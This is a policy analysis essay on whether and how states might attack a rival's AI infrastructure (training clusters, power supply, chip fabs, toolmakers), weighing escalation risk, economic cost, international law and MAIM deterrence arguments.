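Deaths give the victim a strong reason to retaliate and make it hard for the attacker to call the attack limited. A data center needs few staff once it is running, while a fab or a toolmaker may employ thousands at one site. Attacks on power may kill few people directly, but a long blackout kills more later. Delaney, like Hendrycks and his coauthors, recommends building data centers in remote places if sabotage is to remain possible. A government that wants to deter attacks has the opposite incentive. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, Karl Mueller notes that placing assets near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable.

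The 2026 war with Iran showed that civilians depend on data centers. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage to Amazon's data centers in the Gulf as moderate and the disruption as extensive. On March 11, a strike on a data center linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran interrupted salary payments to parts of Iran's armed forces and shut down online banking, at least temporarily. A cluster that only trains models has few outside users, so the public would hardly notice its loss. But most AI chips serve customers, so an attack on half of a country's compute would affect those customers too.

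The risk of escalation may depend most on whose territory the attacker strikes. The clusters and their power supply are mostly on the rival's own soil, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks the two arsenals strongly discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure. He expects neither country would use nuclear weapons over a small or ambiguous attack, but nobody knows in advance which attacks would provoke a nuclear response. Delaney adds that a government may see an attack on AI facilities as more aggressive than the attacker intended, because the facilities are so closely tied to economic and military power.

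Striking suppliers in other countries avoids the rival's homeland but brings in new opponents. The Netherlands belongs to NATO and South Korea has a defense treaty with the United States, so a Chinese attack on a toolmaker or memory plant there could start a war with the United States and its allies. An attack on Taiwan's fabs would probably do the same. The United States has no reason to attack these suppliers, because most are in friendly countries that it can ask to stop selling to China, and the fabs it might want to destroy are in China.

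The number of sites affects both the difficulty and the risk of an attack. In the July 2026 strike model, a serious attack on compute and its supply chain involves several dozen targets, while Mazarr speaks of hundreds. If each strike had an independent 1% chance of setting off a major war, eight strikes would carry a risk of about 8%, and 40 strikes about 33%. In practice the risks aren't independent, because the first missile to land in a nuclear-armed country probably accounts for much of the danger. The forum post that presents the strike model similarly argues that a state already striking the rival's mainland adds little risk by also attacking the supply chain.

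| | Training clusters | Power supply | Advanced fabs | EUV toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths | Probably few | Probably few | Possibly many | Possibly many |
| Civilian dependence | Low for pure training sites, high for shared ones | Very high on a shared grid | High once chip stocks run out | Low at first, growing over years |
| Territory | The rival's | The rival's | Taiwan, or China for Chinese fabs | The Netherlands |
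| Sites for a large effect | Dozens | Many, repeatedly | Far fewer | Very few |
| Reversible? | Not once chips are lost | Yes, if equipment survives | No | No |
| World economic loss | Large, but mostly in one country | Mostly local | Trillions of dollars | Slow, possibly very large |

The ratings are rough judgments and assume that the attacker is known. A covert attack may avoid retaliation, but Mueller points out that attacks small enough to deny may achieve less.

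### What losing Taiwan's chips would cost the world

Published estimates of escalation cost are most detailed for economic loss. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal). Its January 2024 estimate was about $10 trillion (The Columbian). For a blockade without a war, Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) cites a Bloomberg forecast of a 5% fall in global output, similar to the downturns of 2008–09 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

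| Economy | Estimated fall in output in the first year of a war |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed from other recent wars) |
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

These figures cover much more than chips. Bloomberg also assumes that trade between the United States and China stops, that fighting disrupts ports across East Asia, and that financial markets take a shock as large as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An attack that destroyed Taiwan's fabs without starting a war would cost less, although such an attack is hard to imagine.

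Bloomberg's inputs allow a rough estimate for the chips alone. Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of value a year, about 5.3% of world output. If Taiwan's chips were unavailable, Bloomberg expects output of advanced electronics such as smartphones to fall by 60%, and that of cars and other users of older chips by 30%. The direct loss would therefore be between:

30% × $6 trillion ≈ $1.8 trillion and 60% × $6 trillion ≈ $3.6 trillion a year

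Losses at these industries' suppliers would add to this. For comparison, replacing ten gigawatt-scale AI sites at $50 billion each would cost $500 billion.

Bloomberg assumes that a factory with 60% fewer chips makes 60% fewer products. It calls the missing chip a "golden screw", a part without which production stops. Economists made the same assumption about ball bearings in 1943, but German manufacturers found substitutes. Stocks of chips and redesigned products could reduce the loss here too. But the loss would last longer than the one year the estimate covers, since a destroyed fab takes three to five years to return to full output. Chatham House thinks it will take decades to build alternative sources of supply.

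The estimate for a full war leaves out the worst outcomes. Bloomberg assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific region, that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. An attack on AI clusters in either country would break the second assumption.

### The law on dual-use facilities

A peacetime strike on a rival's AI program would probably violate the international law governing when a state may use force. Mueller notes that preemptive war, against an enemy about to attack, may be legal, but that preventive war, against a more distant danger, usually is not. A government that struck because it feared what a rival's AI could do in two years would be acting preventively.

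The law of armed conflict governs how states fight once a conflict begins, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how it applies to the strikes in the Gulf. Every object is either civilian or a military objective, and only military objectives are lawful targets. To qualify, an object must make "an effective contribution to military action", and its loss must offer the attacker "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

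A data center that runs an army's AI systems or processes its intelligence would meet both conditions. A military contract with the owner isn't enough, nor is the fact that the site once trained a model the armed forces now use. Planned military use counts only if it is close to certain. A commercial cluster training a model that might one day have military uses therefore seems to be a civilian object. The cluster would become a much clearer target if the government took it over for a military project.

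Fabs are further from the fighting, but they may still be lawful targets. After Ukraine attacked Russian warehouses in 2026, President Zelensky said they supplied drone components. A July article in Just Security concluded that if he was right, the warehouses were lawful targets. A fab that supplies chips for weapons might be one for the same reason, even if most of its chips go into phones.

Such facilities are called dual-use because they serve both civilians and the military. Even when one is a lawful target, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm. Suppose the army uses 1,000 of a building's 10,000 servers. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they don't weigh the loss of the other 9,000 servers against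 the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that this loss should count, and it also expects the attacker to consider narrower methods if any are feasible. Under both views, the attacker has to count harm to people in and around the building.

The proportionality rule covers only death, injury and damage to civilian objects, whether direct or indirect. Deaths that follow a blackout would count if the attacker could expect them. But most of the trillions of dollars lost after an attack on Taiwan's fabs would not, because lost income is neither an injury nor physical damage. The law therefore gives little weight to the largest cost of attacking fabs.

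Legal opinion on the Gulf strikes is divided. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes them as likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious, because there is no public information on whether any armed force was using those data centers. The facts may be hard to establish in other cases too, because some of the Pentagon's main computing networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, according to Kahn. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also raises the questions of whether data can itself be a military objective and when a data center's civilian staff might lose their protection.

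Neither body of law would necessarily stop a government that believed its survival was at stake. But a clear violation would give the victim a justification for retaliating and make it harder for the attacker's allies to support it.

### The argument for fabs

The case for attacking fabs rests on five premises:

1. Most of the compute that a dangerous AI program would need doesn't exist yet.
2. Fabs take years to replace.
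3. The rival has no good substitute for the lost chips.
4. The resulting delay comes in time to matter.
5. The attacker can bear the cost.

The first premise follows from fast growth. If a program's compute grows 2.5× a year, only about 6% of what it plans to have in three years is already installed. But pooling the country's compute could give a project that now uses 15% of it about six times as much, without any new chips. So the premise holds for national totals but may fail for the project the attacker fears.

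The premise that fabs are slow to replace has more evidence behind it than any other. The main objection is that a finished building elsewhere could shorten the wait. An attacker would also have to expect the victim and its customers to put far more money and people into rebuilding than any company does in peacetime.

Nobody outside Taiwan could replace its most advanced chips within a few years. But the AI program doesn't need all of them replaced, and even a small surviving share of deliveries would shorten the delay considerably. China would also still have its own fabs, unless the attacker struck the mainland too.

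The fourth premise depends on when the attack comes, and it conflicts with the fifth. A country that attacks Taiwan's fabs shares in the economic loss, and China could lose more output than the United States. A government that expected a rival's AI to destroy it might accept losing a tenth of its own output. That loss would be much harder to justify if the danger seemed unlikely or distant, which is when an attack on fabs delays a program most.

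### The timing dilemma

An attack on fabs causes the longest delay early in a build-up, when the rival's models are still weak and the attacker has little evidence that they will ever be dangerous. By the time the evidence is strong, the rival may already have the chips it needs. The forum post behind the strike model argues that this is a serious obstacle, because it is hard to imagine a government doing something so drastic when it would be most useful.

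In this example, waiting would give an attacker better evidence but shorten the delay from a strike. Three years before a possible milestone, a government thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival's program will become dangerous. If it waits two years, it has a 25% chance of seeing warning signs that would raise its estimate to 40%. If it sees none, its estimate falls to zero. By the earlier simple calculation, losing 90% of future deliveries delays a milestone by 12.6 months if it is three years away and 6.4 months if it is one year away.

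| | Attack fabs now | Wait, and attack fabs only after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government attacks | 100% | 25% |
| Chance that an attacked program was dangerous | 10% | 40% |
| Delay if it was | 12.6 months | 6.4 months |
| Expected delay of a dangerous program | 1.3 months | 0.6 months |

With these invented probabilities, waiting halves the expected benefit but cuts the expected harm by three-quarters, if an attack does the same harm at either date. Nine out of ten early attacks would do enormous damage to stop a program that would never have become dangerous. Waiting is therefore the better choice unless the government values a month of delay very highly.

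A government that waits could also attack fabs and clusters together. In the simple calculation, this delays the program by 14.5 months whenever it happens, so the expected delay would be about 1.5 months, slightly more than from attacking fabs early. But it would require a large attack on the rival's homeland, and pooling could cancel much of the delay.

The dilemma eases if evidence comes early. A rival's public commitment to build superintelligence, or good intelligence about its plans, might persuade a government to act years before the capabilities of the rival's models would. The dilemma gets worse if progress is sudden, because the warning may come too late for an attack on fabs to have any effect.

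### Clusters and power as limited attacks

Attacks on clusters or power cause a shorter delay than attacks on fabs, but they can show a rival that the attacker is serious, and they leave both sides time to negotiate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reserve physical attacks for cases where milder sabotage fails. They expect sabotage to target the project that causes the fear, which a strike on Taiwan's fabs would not do. Hendrycks and Khoja have since defended MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

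A limited attack has some advantages. Delaney argues that a state that starts with small-scale sabotage lets its rival learn where the limits are without prior agreement. The forum post on the strike model adds that a small, decisive strike is easier to combine with an offer to negotiate and gives the victim less justification for an all-out response. The post's own results, however, suggest that a small strike would not be decisive, because the victim would soon replace a handful of lost data centers.

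Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI sabotage lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence stable. AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response in the way that an unmistakable nuclear attack does. Satellites and radar can detect incoming missiles, but a rival could conceal an AI project or how capable it is. A nuclear strike is also almost certain to cause terrible damage, whereas a developer may simply move its training run to another site after sabotage.

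They add that a rival can deter the sabotage. In 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even the milder steps could be very risky for China. A missile strike on a data center would be riskier still. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to be a co-author of the MAIM paper answers some of these points by proposing a specific red line: a rival should not set thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research. The commenter argues that such research would take months to produce a decisive lead and that other states could detect and disrupt it. This red line is much clearer than "superintelligence", but developers are already automating their research gradually, so anyone enforcing it would have to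 decide how much automation is too much.

*Refining MAIM*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, finds that the MAIM proposal in its current form doesn't meet the general conditions for successful deterrence. These include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it.

The strikes in the Gulf suggest another difficulty with signals, which is that others may not understand them. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces, but Just Security found it unclear how drone strikes would do that. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran may have had several aims or simply wanted to show what it could do. At the end of March, according to Asia Society, Iran's Revolutionary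 Guards declared 18 American companies in the Gulf "legitimate targets", which made the message broader but not much clearer. A signal about AI would have to be far more precise, because the rival would need to know which project to stop, how to prove it had stopped, and what it would get in return.

Retaliation in kind may not be enough to prevent limited attacks. In Mueller's chess analogy, a state losing the AI race might gladly trade its rook for the leader's queen. If China destroyed a large American cluster and the United States destroyed a smaller Chinese one, China might consider the exchange a success. To deter the attack, Washington would have to threaten something worse than an equal response, which makes it harder to keep the conflict small.

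Cutting a cluster's power spares the chips, but it makes a good signal only if the cluster has its own supply, because the public might reasonably see a blackout across a shared grid as the start of a general war.

### One estimate of whether threats would work

Delaney has tried to put numbers on the argument. He imagines that the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage, and gives his own probability for each of three premises:

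- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China takes action against the American program (60%).
- If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

He concludes that such threats or attacks have a roughly 25% chance of slowing AI development by at least six months. This is one analyst's judgment. Raising every probability in his estimate by ten points would give 39%, and lowering every one by ten points would give 15%.

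Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, whether or not the United States then gives up the race. The 25% is better read as the chance that the United States is attacked, loses at least six months and then gives up. It excludes cases where threats work without any attack.

Delaney wrote the estimate, coauthored the critique with Wildeford, and mentored the 2026 strike model's author. Agreement among these three analyses is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected ones would be.

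### The case against attacking any of them

An attack may delay a rival's AI program without making the added time very useful to the attacker. The forum post on the strike model argues that a government attacked over its AI program would probably nationalize the surviving compute, move it to protected sites and put the military or the intelligence services in charge. That government would then have more reason to build AI for fighting its attacker and less reason to share anything about safety. This would make safety research harder to do and its results harder to check, which would defeat the purpose if the attacker wanted more time for that research. An attacker that feared domination would have given the likely winner of the race a reason to treat it as an enemy.

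An attack might lead the rival to nationalize its AI program and make it secret. Osirak is a partial precedent, since Iraq started a covert nuclear weapons program after Israel destroyed the reactor there. The argument is weaker if the rival had already nationalized its program and made it secret. In that case an attack could do little to change how the program is run, and might only slow it.

Researchers also disagree about whether a delay would make the world safer. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how far their rivals have come. A delay of a year or two would lengthen that period. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the danger is speed, because competitors under pressure neglect safety. A delay would help only if the pressure also fell, and an attack would probably increase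 it.

James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor, argues that AGI won't let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or build a perfect defense against one, partly because nobody could test the strike or the defense under real conditions. If he is right, such a power could fall behind in AI and still protect itself from invasion, and a preventive war would risk nuclear retaliation to avoid a smaller danger. Mueller replies that a leader who wrongly expects to be disarmed may attack anyway. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces.

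Mazarr goes further and would give up the threat of attack altogether. He thinks neither country can credibly threaten to destroy hundreds of targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's AI will never be good enough to justify a war. With each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough, MAIM could turn into what he and two colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM might also encourage racing, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to stop them.

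Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is the mix of restraint, intelligence, investment and protection described earlier. The United States would adopt its promise not to attack as formal doctrine and cooperate with China on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. It would also keep the ability to retaliate by many means, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. Mazarr considers this protection the most important part because he expects the main dangers to be a series of AI-enabled attacks and accidents rather than one sudden shift in power.

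A promise not to attack is hard to rely on. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to settle their fears. The leading country faces a similar problem when it promises not to abuse its lead. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said before reaching superintelligence could bind it afterward, when other countries could no longer hold it to its word.

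Mazarr's strategy also depends on gradual progress. He reports that, so far, most Chinese experts see AI as a long competition in which putting the technology to use matters as much as having the best model. While progress remains gradual, neither China nor the United States has much reason to attack. If either came to expect a sudden and permanent defeat, restraint would mean accepting that defeat on the basis of a rival's promise. Mazarr argues that a country's own investment in AI should keep it from falling that far behind. This may reassure China less than the United States, because American export controls are designed to hold China back.
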